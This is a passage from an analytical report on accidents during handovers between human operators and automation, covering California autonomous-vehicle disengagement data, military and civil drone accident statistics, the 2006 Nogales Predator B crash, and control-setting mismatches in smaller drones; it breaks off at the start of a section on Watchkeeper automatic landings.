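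The model also extracted the driving mode, but the article's text gives no count of collisions after a disengagement. Pokorny and Høye's figures are therefore still the best available, though they are more than four years old. A newer breakdown would be hard to compare with theirs because many test cars no longer have anyone in the driving seat.

In the year to November 2023, companies tested for about 5.8 million miles with a safety driver and 3.3 million without one, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). The following year, they tested for 3.9 million miles with a safety driver and 0.6 million without one, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

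A company that moves from testing to a commercial service drives under a deployment permit. Disengagement reporting does not apply there, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), so the drop doesn't mean that driverless cars were disappearing. Data on driverless cars are also scattered. To count crashes in San Francisco up to July 2023, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) had to combine mileage from the state's utilities commission with crash reports from the federal road safety regulator.

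A car with nobody in the driving seat cannot crash just after a driver takes over, so as more of the fleet goes driverless, the share of collisions that follow a disengagement will fall even if test drivers get no better at taking over. This may have contributed to the drop from 19% to 8% that Pokorny and Høye observed. Their own explanation for the growing share of collisions in autonomous mode is that better technology lets companies use that mode more of the time.

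The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that replace the disengagement count with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The state approved the rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. The DMV explained that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under the new rules, a company reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

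This change makes it easier to measure the software's reliability, since cautious drivers no longer make a system look worse, but harder to judge the drivers. Companies will no longer have to report unnecessary interventions as takeovers, because no malfunction prompts them. An unnecessary intervention may still appear in the state's records if the car hits something. It might also appear if the car brakes hard, but the hard-braking rule that the DMV proposed in February covers only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes many city streets.

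## Accident records of military and civil drones

Drone accident records rarely include how long before a crash somebody took control, so researchers can't use them to calculate even the rough collision rate that California's records permit. Most studies instead report the share of accidents that involved human error, which is a cruder measure. It covers takeovers that went wrong, but also bad planning, skipped checks and poor flying by pilots who had been in control all along. A high share is therefore only weak evidence that takeovers cause accidents, while a low share is better evidence against that claim, as long as it includes mistakes people made while responding to a fault.

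### Human factors in five military fleets

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, classified American military drone accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He first assigned each accident to a broad category, mainly human factors, maintenance, or aircraft (a mechanical or electrical failure). Mechanics' mistakes counted as maintenance because mechanics aren't part of the flight crew. An accident could go into more than one category, for example if a part failed and the display didn't properly show the crew the failure. He then divided the human-factors accidents by type, such as a procedural error or an inadequate alarm.

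Williams worked from the causes stated in the records, the opinions of safety-centre staff and his own judgement. Many of the records were summaries or single sentences. He analysed each fleet separately because their controls had little in common.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Human factors | Aircraft failure | Usual landing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | 16 (50%) | By hand, from beside the runway |
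| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | 10 (42%), plus 6 (25%) involving the automatic landing system | Automatic |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 68 (28%) | 156 (65%) | By hand, within sight of the aircraft |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | 5 (42%) | By hand, using a camera in the nose |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | Automatic |

Human factors outnumbered aircraft failures only in the Predator fleet, where they were involved in 8 of 12 accidents. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 35% to 90%, so the Predator's true share could have been lower than the Hunter's.

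Of these drones, the Hunter comes closest to having a planned takeover on every flight. A pilot in the ground station sets altitude, heading and speed with knobs, and the autopilot flies the aircraft. A second pilot beside the runway then takes over and lands it by hand, using a controller like those used for model aircraft. This pilot made a landing error in 7 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents. The Pioneer also needs an outside pilot for landing, and landing errors occurred in 46 of its 68 human-factors accidents.

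These errors followed a takeover, but Williams attributes them at least partly to the controls. When the aircraft flies towards the pilot, left and right are reversed. The reversal remains after the pilot has had a minute to adjust, so these accidents are stronger evidence of a difficult manual task than of a problem with the change of control.

The Shadow's automatic landing system figured in 25% of that fleet's accidents, while pilots' landing errors figured in 22% of Hunter accidents and 19% of Pioneer accidents. Without the number of landings, it's impossible to tell which method was safer, but the automatic system clearly didn't eliminate landing accidents. The British Army later lost several Watchkeeper drones, which also had automatic landing.

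### Accidents caused by the handover itself

Williams also describes a few accidents in which the transfer of control created the danger. In one, a Shadow's landing system failed and the aircraft came down damaged. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but its antenna was broken and it never received the signal. The same ground station then took control of a second Shadow that was approaching to land. The software was still waiting for an acknowledgement, so it sent the stop command to the second aircraft, which also crashed.

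A Predator crew did the steps of a handover checklist out of order and turned off both the engine and the system that keeps the aircraft stable, and the aircraft dived into the ground. In a Hunter accident, the outside pilot took control without checking the control box, where a switch was in the wrong position. An Altair, an aircraft related to the Predator, was being tested with the Coast Guard when it lost its engine during a transfer because a fuel switch at the receiving station was out of position. It was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. A similar mismatch in control positions destroyed a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006.

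These are good examples of accidents that a handover caused, but there are few of them. Only one of the eight Predator accidents that Williams listed under human factors involved a transfer of control between stations, and most of the others were other kinds of procedural error. He still thought the problem distinctive enough to pursue, and *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) treats the transfer of control as one of three flight-control problems behind drone accidents.

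His first report also explains why a sudden takeover from the Predator's autopilot would be difficult. The pilot's main display didn't show whether the autopilot was on, and the stick had no effect while it was on. Pilots had to go through four menus to switch it off, which took about seven seconds on average. In one Hunter accident, a ground crew member had switched the autopilot off, and no display showed the pilot that it was off.

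### The dispute over Predator landings

In 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticised the Air Force for landing its Predators by hand. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that the service had lost a third of all the Predators it had ever bought and had still not budgeted for automatic landing. He attributed a significant fraction of the losses to the ground control station or to how pilots operated it or the aircraft. He expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to cut losses by 25%. He cited the Army as a better example because it was adopting automatic landing for its larger drones.

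Christian's *No Robot in the Loop Here!* reports the figures that Young's spokesman sent out afterwards. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the military's most serious category. The spokesman attributed 36% of the 65 losses (about 23 aircraft) to human error and said that many of these stemmed from problems with the ground station. About 15% "of the total" were lost during landing.

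It isn't clear which total he meant. If he meant the 65 Predators lost, about 10 crashed on landing, and a perfect automatic system would have prevented less than a sixth of the losses. If he meant the 195 bought, about 29 crashed on landing, which is nearly half the losses. Williams's data fit the smaller number better, because only one of his 12 Predator accidents involved a landing error.

Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force, arguing that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator because the one on the Global Hawk weighed too much. The Air Force had also been ordered to get as many drones as possible over Iraq and Afghanistan, and was keeping 35 patrols of Predators and Reapers in the air at once. The Army's Predator variant, the Sky Warrior, would have automatic landing but was still years from combat.

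The magazine also attributed many of the landing accidents to the time commands took to travel from pilots in the United States to aircraft thousands of miles away. That delay makes a hand-flown landing much harder. According to the magazine, the Air Force had since reduced accidents by stationing landing crews near the runway. If so, the delay was at least part of the problem, and the comparison with the Army doesn't isolate the effect of flying by hand.

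The two services also differed in who flew their drones and from where. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* describes Army operators as enlisted specialists who deployed with the troops, and Air Force operators as officers who had trained on crewed aircraft and flew most of each mission from the United States. Young's office had no Army accident data to compare with its Predator figures.

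A fair comparison needs accident rates, because a fleet that flies more will lose more aircraft. It should also account for how much each type has flown, because a new type usually crashes more often per hour than it does later. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, make this point about an earlier comparison. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft per 100,000 flight hours. But the Predator fleet had flown only about 141,000 hours in total by then, and the A-10 more than four million.

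Young's argument was also about manual and automatic landing, not the moment of takeover. A pilot who had been in control for an hour could still land worse than an autopilot, and takeovers could be dangerous even in a fleet that always lands automatically. The Air Force's remedy for signal delay made handovers more important, because the crew at the runway had to pass the aircraft to the distant crew after take-off and take it back before landing.

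### After automatic landing arrived

The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018. The current version of its successor, the Reaper, made its first automatic landing for the service on 7 August that year, according to ASDNews' *USAF Completes 1st Auto-Land Using MQ-9 Block 5* (2018). The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing* reports that testing finished in October 2020 and included landings in crosswinds and after the radio link had failed. An attack squadron of the Air Force's 432nd Wing first used automatic landing in August 2021, according to Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*.

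Trainee MQ-9 crews now learn to use the automated system to take off and land over a satellite link, but a human crew must still monitor the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. This can remove the handover to a local crew, but the distant crew may still have to take over from the automation.

There appears to be no published count of Reaper landing accidents before and after the change, so Young's prediction remains untested. In FlightGlobal, a marketing director at the manufacturer says automatic take-off and landing have been proven to reduce the possibility of human error, but he gives no figures.

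The nearest substitute is the Sky Warrior, which the Army renamed the Gray Eagle and which lands automatically. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, reports that human error accounted for an average of 41% of the aircraft's more serious mishaps over five years. Young's office put the Predator figure at 36%. The two offices may have defined human error differently, and a share can stay the same while the number of accidents falls. Still, if hand-flown landings had been the main source of human error, a fleet without them should have had a much lower share of mishaps from human error.

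### Equipment failures in Army and civil records

Koch, a warrant officer at the Army's safety centre, says that materiel failures (faults in the equipment) cause most of the Army's drone mishaps, as they did in earlier years, though he wrote mainly to warn commanders about human error. The share of Shadow drone mishaps caused by human error rose from 17% in fiscal years 2016 to 2018 to 40% in the next three.

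That rise probably reflects more mistakes per flight hour, because the Shadow's mishap rate nearly doubled over roughly the same period. The fleet's annual flying fell from about 77,000 hours to 31,000, so loss of practice is one possible explanation. But Koch's examples are mostly of poor preparation. One crew didn't load the terrain data and flew the aircraft into the ground, another ignored an ice warning, and a third entered the wrong settings for a lost radio link. In the example closest to a bad takeover, a crew launched the aircraft in the wrong flight mode, with a control surface set to push the nose down, and it pitched down as soon as it took off.

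Civil records also point mainly to equipment problems. *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (Wild, Murray and Baxter, 2016) covers 152 events from 2006 to 2015, about a quarter of them accidents and the rest less serious incidents. It groups the safety issues into human factors, organisational issues, equipment problems and environmental issues. Equipment problems were much more common among the drones than among commercial airliners. RMIT University's press release on the study, *Tech issues cause most drone accidents, study finds* (2016), attributes 64% of the events to technical problems, most often a broken communication link between pilot and aircraft.

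The sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Wild and colleagues took every case they could find in public databases, at a time when operators had no general duty to report. They argue that the sample is effectively random because its split between accidents and incidents matches the airline data, but two samples with the same split can have completely different causes. Someone who has crashed a drone may also prefer to blame the radio link, and an analyst can do little to check that from a brief report.

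Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that human intervention is the main cause of drone accidents. When the link to the aircraft breaks, the pilot cannot take over, and the aircraft either follows its automatic response, if it has one, or falls.

### Too late, or not at all

Two newer studies look more closely at what people did once a civil drone was in trouble. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025, *Aeronautical Journal*) analysed 64 British accident reports from April 2015 to July 2021, 60 of which involved loss of control in flight. Its framework places causes and contributing factors on a timeline, from conditions before the day of the flight to any attempt at recovery. The operators were mostly inexperienced, with a median of 10.5 hours on the type of drone they crashed.

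Accidents in which nobody took over were far more common in the reports than accidents in which a takeover went badly. In 35 accidents (55%), nobody tried to recover the aircraft, because the operator had too little time, had lost sight of it or hadn't realised that anything was wrong. Operators switched to manual control in about 14 accidents and used the return-home function or the emergency motor stop in about 13. Only three aircraft were recovered, so most of the switches to manual control (at least 11 of about 14) didn't save the drone.

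This doesn't show that switching to manual usually fails, because successful switches rarely lead to an accident report. It also doesn't show that the switch made things worse. In many of these cases the equipment didn't respond to the operator, and after a total loss of power no input would have helped.

El Safany and Bromfield attribute 6% of the accidents to operator error and 34% to manufacturing faults. They define the cause as the first event in the sequence and treat everything after it as a contributing factor, so a mistake made while taking over in response to a fault never counts as the cause. For example, if a motor fails and the operator then takes over and steers the wrong way, the cause is the motor failure.

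Operator error also made up 14% of the 81 contributing factors, or about 11 errors, in addition to about 4 that caused accidents. If no accident appears in both groups, operators made a relevant error in about 15 of the 64 accidents, or 23%. El Safany and Bromfield suggest that operators' responses, rather than their initial errors, cause most of the accidents, but about 11 contributing errors are too few to support that.

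Paradis, Mbaye and colleagues at NASA read 101 FAA records dated from 2016 to 2022 for *A Grounded Theory of UAS Reported Accidents* and built their categories from the wording of the reports. They use "drone takeover" to mean that the automation takes control from the pilot, the reverse of a human takeover. For example, a drone may start to land or fly home by itself because its battery is low or its link has failed.

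Some drones crashed because an automatic manoeuvre steered them into a structure and the pilot had too little time to regain control. One operator started a pre-programmed flight and the drone climbed straight into a power line. In another case, an autopilot kept raising the nose as the aircraft lost speed, and the pilot couldn't take over before it crashed. In these cases, the automation caused the danger, and an earlier takeover might have helped.

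Other reports fit the claim better. One pilot hit a car after moving the stick the wrong way because the drone was facing him. The pilots who landed the Hunter had trouble with the same reversal. Another pilot used the return-home button to bring back a runaway drone, but it flew off again at full speed after the pilot resumed manual control. It is unclear from the report whether the pilot's inputs or a fault caused this. Paradis and colleagues don't estimate how common any of these patterns are, because many accidents are never reported.

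### What counts as human error

The coding rule in El Safany and Bromfield's study is one of several that can change how large a part people appear to play in accidents. The effect is easiest to see for the Predator, which many researchers have studied. Jaussi and Hoffmann collect Williams's result and three later ones by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), and Giese, Carr and Chahl (2013). The research psychologist Robert Nullmeyer also told a conference that human error caused 83% of recent Predator mishaps, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

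| Source | Events | Human share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 12 Predator accidents, 1999–2003 | 67% | Any human-factors issue |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 42 Air Force mishaps, mostly Predators, 1993–2003 | 79% | Any human-factors cause |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 95 Predator mishaps and near misses, 1997–2005 | 51% | A failure by a crew member |
| Young's office | 65 Predator losses, 1994–2009 | 36% | "Human error", undefined |
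| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 Predator and Reaper mishaps, 2004–2012 | 42% | Any human error |
| Nullmeyer | Recent Predator mishaps | 83% | "Human error", undefined |

Differences in coding can explain much of the spread, but not all of it, because the periods and types of event also differ. Giese, Carr and Chahl found human error in 42% of their cases, and operator error was the main cause in 59% of those. Counting only the cases where operator error was the main cause would give about 25%.

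Allowing several causes per accident can also raise the share attributed to human factors. Williams assigned 15 causes to 12 Predator accidents, and human factors were involved in 67% of the accidents. At most seven involved the aircraft or its maintenance, so at least five involved human factors alone. If he had allowed only one cause per accident and always chosen the mechanical one when both applied, the human share could have fallen to 42%. His counts for the Pioneer add up to 239, the number of accidents, which suggests that he gave each accident only one category. This may be one reason the Pioneer's human share looks so low.

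The share of accidents caused by human error also depends on how many accidents have other causes. Suppose a fleet has 10 accidents from human error and 10 from faulty equipment, and engineers then prevent 8 of the equipment accidents. The human share rises from 50% to 83%, although human error still causes 10 accidents. Nullmeyer said that equipment had been the main factor from 1997 to 2006, so a drop in equipment failures could explain part of the shift he saw. It can't explain all of it if, as the magazine reports, the mishap rate itself was rising mostly because of human error.

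"Human factors" can also include failures that most people would blame on software. In the one Global Hawk accident in that category, a bug in the planning software set a taxi speed of 155 knots. The crew, unaware of the setting, told the aircraft to taxi, and it ran off the runway. In 2013, a Predator was lost to lightning after its crew agreed to stay half an hour longer than a weather technician had first advised, to support a base that expected an attack. An Air Force board found no human factors in that loss.

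None of these categories separates takeovers from other errors, and they can hide a takeover completely, as a Reaper crash in Nevada in June 2016 described by Jaussi and Hoffmann shows. The crew had received the aircraft from the launch crew about two minutes earlier, at 8,500 feet. While working through the handover checklist, they activated the autopilot's minimum altitude setting without realising it was set to 9,000 feet, and the aircraft began to climb.

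The pilot thought the climb was a malfunction. To gain manual control quickly, he used a command meant for landing, which switched off the autopilot and the automatic protection against stalling. He reduced power and went back to the checklist without lowering the nose enough. The aircraft lost speed, he missed the stall warnings, and it spiralled into the ground.

Without the takeover, the autopilot would probably have climbed another 500 feet and levelled off. The takeover was therefore very likely unnecessary. It resulted from mode confusion and removed the protection that might have saved the aircraft. The investigation board coded the human factor in the accident as "task misprioritization".

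## The Predator B crash at Nogales and controls set for another task

The best-documented accident caused by a control-position mismatch is the crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the drone and used it to patrol the southern border, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. This was the first drone accident the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the sequence of events to the second from recorded flight data.

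### One lever with two jobs

The crew worked in a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew the aircraft from the first console, while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the second. Either console could control the aircraft or the camera, so the pilot could move to the second if the first failed.

Each console had a condition lever. On the console being used to fly the aircraft, the lever controlled the engine's fuel valve and the propeller, while on the other console it controlled the camera's iris.

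| Lever position | Effect when the console flies the aircraft | Effect when the console runs the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Aft | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to the wind) | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which was harmless as long as their console wasn't controlling the aircraft. The checklist for switching consoles therefore told the pilot to match the new console's levers to the old one's before switching. It also called for a pilot in each seat, in case they had to switch back.

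### From the frozen screen to the crash

Before take-off that evening, a technician couldn't establish a link between the aircraft and the pilot's console. On the advice of the manufacturer's support staff, he swapped the main processor cards of the two consoles. The link then worked, and the aircraft took off at 18:51, almost two hours late. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, the NTSB objected that such a swap may just move the fault to the backup console.

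The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00, with the aircraft assigned to 15,000 feet. Later, the lower screen on his console went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to move to the second console, and the camera operator gave up the seat there and left the station.

The pilot checked that the ignition and the stability system were on, which are the first two of the five checklist items. But he wasn't using the checklist, and he skipped the other three items, which were to match the levers. He told investigators that he had been in a hurry.

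| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The data show the condition lever in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears on a display |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up and then down |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video |
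| About 03:49 | Last radar contact |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits rising ground at about 3,800 feet |

If the aircraft was at its assigned altitude when the engine stopped, it glided down at an average of about 660 feet per minute. Shortly after 03:40, controllers contacted an air defence unit, which reported a last contact at 10,400 feet. The aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

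### Why nobody restarted the engine

The NTSB found that the second console was working normally and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. The engine was designed to restart automatically when the propeller slowed below 1,488 revolutions per minute, but only if the condition lever was in the forward third of its range. Pushing that lever forward in the first moments might have been enough to restart the engine.

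The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The upper display on his original console normally showed engine readings, which turned red when they fell too low. The second console didn't show them there, because a camera operator doesn't need them. A lower display showed the engine warning, but it highlighted several other warnings too and didn't rank them by urgency. An alarm also sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

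According to the technician, the pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too. The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure, in which the aircraft flies a programmed route by itself until somebody regains contact. The pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet, but it couldn't climb without engine power. A colleague had also left the procedure's starting altitude programmed at 9,000 feet. The radio link needed a direct line of sight, which the aircraft soon lost as it descended.

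The backup satellite link was also unavailable, because the aircraft was running on its battery after the engine stopped and had shut the link down to save power. The automatic ignition depended on that link, so the engine failure had disabled part of the equipment for restarting the engine. The crew returned control to the automation when they switched off the transmitter, but the aircraft could not reopen its fuel valve without a command from a person.

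### What would have happened without the transfer

Without the transfer, the aircraft would probably have kept flying. The autopilot was holding its altitude, speed and heading, and investigators later found no fault in the engine. The crew could also have triggered the lost-link procedure from the start, with the engine running. Controllers told the NTSB that the aircraft had flown a lost-link route several times before and returned to its airfield. Or the crew could have tried to regain contact from a mobile control station that was running nearby.

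That option was also risky. With the altitude setting at 9,000 feet, the aircraft could have descended below the 14,000-foot floor of its reserved airspace and into the path of other traffic. The frozen console gave the pilot a good reason to change consoles, but it doesn't fully explain the crash, because the lever position stopped the engine.

The Nogales crash is therefore strong evidence that a handover can cause an accident. It is weaker evidence about people taking over from automation, because the pilot was switching control from one console to another while the autopilot was on. Bainbridge's explanation doesn't fit the first few seconds, because the fuel valve closed before the pilot's flying skill or understanding of the situation could make any difference. Both mattered in the two minutes that followed.

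### Causes beyond the pilot

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. It found that the repeated console failures, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's weak oversight contributed to the crash.

The instructor's absence mattered because the pilot was not fully qualified. He had 519 hours on the Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, and the older model has no condition lever that needs matching. He had also missed five training events, including those on ground and airborne handovers. A CBP trainee had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was in the station whenever he flew. On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp, and the pilot had to call him by mobile phone. The instructor arrived just after the crew had switched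 off the transmitter and said that the controls were in the wrong positions.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue that the NTSB focused too much on the people closest to the accident. They use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which starts with the operators' unsafe acts and works back to the conditions that made those acts likely, then to the supervision and the organisations involved.

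The unsafe acts include the skipped checklist, the camera operator's departure and the technician's failure to take the co-pilot role that CBP's procedures required. They list the double-purpose lever, the frozen displays and the ignition system's dependence on the satellite link among the conditions behind these acts. At the organisational level, they criticise General Atomics for asking CBP to approve a pilot who hadn't finished his training, and for not sufficiently analysing how the system could fail. They also blame CBP for tolerating the console failures; a log recorded 16 in less than five months. No Predator B simulator was available, so pilots couldn't practise emergencies safely. The Air Force and CBP officials who approved pilots had no clear division of responsibility.

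The NTSB addressed more of these organisational causes than Carrigan and colleagues suggest; they present most of them as ones it missed. In its letter to CBP, the NTSB criticised the lack of a documented maintenance programme and of staff qualified to oversee the contractor. It also noted that CBP had never required a full safety assessment of the aircraft, and recommended a systematic safety process. Carrigan and colleagues differ more clearly from the NTSB in treating the missing simulator and the confused approval system as causes. The NTSB reported the facts behind both but included neither in its formal statement of cause.

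It is hard to tell how much each of these causes mattered. Analysts who use a framework with a category for organisational failures will usually find some, and Carrigan and colleagues don't estimate whether, for example, simulator training would have prevented the crash. The evidence is strongest for the instructor's absence and the lever's second function. The instructor recognised the fault almost immediately when he saw the console, and if the lever had controlled only the engine, nobody would have had a reason to leave it in the middle during a flight.

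Carrigan and colleagues describe the lever problem as mode confusion. The pilot did misunderstand the aircraft's state, but the engine stopped because of the lever's position. The fuel would also have been cut off if the pilot had fully understood both consoles but forgotten to move the lever.

### How a mismatch arises

A lever, stick or switch stays in its last position even when it isn't controlling anything. When its console takes control of the vehicle, the system immediately applies that position, as if the pilot had just chosen it. Pilots of crewed aircraft rarely face this problem when one hands control to the other, because the controls on both sides of the cockpit do the same job, as Concannon and Worrells point out in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*.

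The July 2004 incident in which the Altair's engine stopped was a direct precedent. Its crew were also changing consoles because one had malfunctioned, but the pilot restarted the engine using his checklist. Williams described the incident in a report dated April 2006, the month of the Nogales crash.

The wrong setting can be somewhere other than on a lever, as his other cases show. In the Hunter accident where a ground crew member had switched off the autopilot, the outside pilot didn't notice because he took off by hand. He then passed the aircraft to the pilot in the ground station, who was counting on the autopilot and realised too late that the aircraft was descending. In the Shadow accident, the forgotten setting was an unacknowledged engine-stop command in the station's software.

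Williams concludes that the crew receiving control often didn't know how the system was set, either because somebody hadn't followed a checklist or because the displays didn't show the settings. He adds that almost every drone system then in use had suffered mishaps during transfers. A transfer can also contribute to an accident when no control is set wrongly. In June 2003, the experimental solar-powered Helios broke up in turbulence, and investigators found that preparing to hand over the flight had added to the pilot's workload in the preceding ten minutes.

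### Throttle positions in small drones

The same problem can occur on a small drone with one pilot and one hand controller. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) describe two incidents with their own drones, which fly search-and-rescue missions autonomously under a pilot's supervision. In one, the pilot took control by switching to a manual mode while the throttle stick was fully down. The drone wobbled as it tried to stabilise and landed hard.

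The throttle was down because the flight-control software would arm the motors only with the stick in its lowest position. But a pilot who takes over in flight needs the stick near the middle, or the drone drops. The team had therefore told pilots to move the stick to the middle during take-off, in case they had to take over later. Pilots almost always remembered, but they often left it slightly off-center because they were supervising several drones at once.

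In spring 2023, a drone crossed the boundary of its permitted area and switched to the same manual mode, with the throttle only slightly above the middle. It flew off course and climbed to 734 feet, well above the legal limit of 400. Besides the throttle setting, the pilot had failed to program a response to crossing the boundary, and he lost track of the drone's path and reacted late.

Chambers and colleagues then looked for similar failures by fuzz testing, which means running software with many varied inputs to see what breaks. They ran 700 simulated flights in which a program changed modes, moved the throttle or stopped the motors at different moments. Two researchers repeated 29 of these flights on the simulator with a real hand controller, and the team judged 19 of the results problematic. Five involved incorrect stick positions, including two in which the throttle was in the wrong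 position. These numbers don't show how often takeovers go wrong, because the team chose abnormal flights.

Some failures in the tests had causes other than the stick position. In one, the autopilot resisted the pilot's attempt to stop the motors, and the simulated drone crashed. In another, the pilot switched to manual during a climb, and the drone kept climbing, reaching 377 metres before a tester ordered it to land.

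The team's records also include a takeover that probably prevented an accident. In August 2023, a wrong altitude reading sent a drone towards a point very close to the ground, and the pilot had to step in immediately. Removing manual control would have eliminated the risk of a badly placed throttle, but also the pilot's ability to intervene.

### A disarm switch near Coventry

On 25 March 2025, a mismatch brought down a much larger drone, although nobody had tried to take control. The drone, a 39-kilogram Phoenix Wings Orca, was flying between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital, according to the AAIB (2025), Britain's air accident investigator. The remote pilot controlled it from a computer some miles away. A safety pilot stood at the hospital with a hand controller for taking manual control or disarming the motors in an emergency.

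Both pilots had to set their controls to disarm after each landing and set them back before each take-off. They coordinated these settings over two-way radios. Five flights went well in about an hour. On the sixth, the safety pilot most likely still had his switch at disarm when the drone took off from the farm, beyond the range of his controller.

About halfway to the hospital, the drone came within range. Because of a software bug, the switch setting cut the power to the motors and disabled the emergency parachute. The drone stalled and fell from 60 metres into a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre. Nobody was injured.

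The AAIB based its account on a form that the pilot submitted, but recorded data confirm that the controller was set to disarm when it connected to the drone. As at Nogales, the setting had been correct for the earlier situation, here a drone parked on the ground, which a disarm switch is meant to make safe. But the software contributed more than it did at Nogales, because a system that checked whether the drone was airborne could have ignored the old setting or prompted the pilot to confirm it.

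### Ways to prevent a mismatch

The simplest remedy is to match the settings before the transfer, which at Nogales depended on the pilot remembering to do it. The checklist was correct and within reach, but he was dealing with a frozen console and didn't open it. According to the technician, he did have time to phone his instructor before switching. More training might help, but Carrigan and colleagues argue that designers should expect operators to make mistakes.

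In a spoken check, one pilot reads out a setting, and the other looks at the control and answers. The Coventry crew's checklist had no such exchange for the disarm switch, and the AAIB concluded that this made a mismatch more likely to go unnoticed. CHIRP, a British confidential safety-reporting programme, recommends the exchange whenever pilots pass control between them. It also recommends that crews check easily knocked switches just before taking control. Neither body compares accident rates with and without spoken checks. The Nogales crash shows a weakness of any check that needs two people, because the person who should have helped was in the room but took no part.

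A system can also block the transfer of control while the two consoles' settings disagree. Such a block was proposed for the Predator B after the crash, but the NTSB couldn't assess it in October 2007 because CBP and General Atomics hadn't released the design details. Carrigan and colleagues also recommend a block, but warn that it has to work when the first console has failed, since that is when crews most need the second. If it relied on lever positions from a frozen console, it could lock the pilot out of the only working one. Comparing the second console's lever positions with the aircraft's actual engine state would avoid this, if the aircraft's data were still arriving.

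The only later evidence on the Predator B is a 2012 survey. Concannon, who worked for General Atomics, and Worrells asked crew members who flew the company's drones in US civil airspace whether the NTSB's recommendations had led to changes. Of 39 who gave usable answers, 34 agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent an accidental engine shutdown. Fewer agreed that critical faults had adequate visual warnings (28) or sound warnings (24). The answers about shutdowns don't show whether the measures included blocking a transfer between consoles when their controls didn't match, and crew members' opinions can't show whether the measures worked.

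Williams suggests displays that show the receiving pilot every critical setting, and a "yoked" connection that makes the new station's settings match the old one's. Ordinary levers can't move by themselves, so the system would have to keep the old setting until the pilot moved the lever to match it. He reports no trials of either idea.

Chambers and colleagues instead removed the conflict that had put the throttle in the wrong place. They rewrote the take-off routine so that the motors could start with the stick in the middle, and designed alerts for when the stick moved from the middle after take-off. The new routine spares pilots an adjustment at a busy moment, and it worked in a field test. One test can't show how much the change reduces hard landings.

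## Watchkeeper crashes and the choice to override an automatic landing

The pilot at Nogales could have restarted the engine by moving a lever. Crews of the Watchkeeper, the British Army's surveillance drone, have much less direct control. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry* (2016) into one Watchkeeper crash, an onboard computer moves all the flying controls, and the crew can only send it commands from a ground station. The drone weighs up to 500 kilograms, has an 11-metre wingspan, and takes off and lands automatically, as John Young had wanted the Predator to do.

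A Watchkeeper crew that distrusts an automatic landing can't fly the landing by hand. They can order an abort, which sends the drone round for another attempt, or cut the engine. They can also switch off some of the conditions under which the computer would abort by itself. This isn't strictly a takeover, because the computer keeps flying, but crews had done it before two of the five Watchkeeper losses up to 2018, and had cut the engine before a third.

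### How the software detects a landing

A prototype Watchkeeper had a switch on its main landing gear to detect contact with the ground. Thales, the main contractor, replaced it with software because similar switches had failed on an earlier drone and the Army wanted to use rough airstrips. The computer now infers a touchdown from the drone's height and motion:

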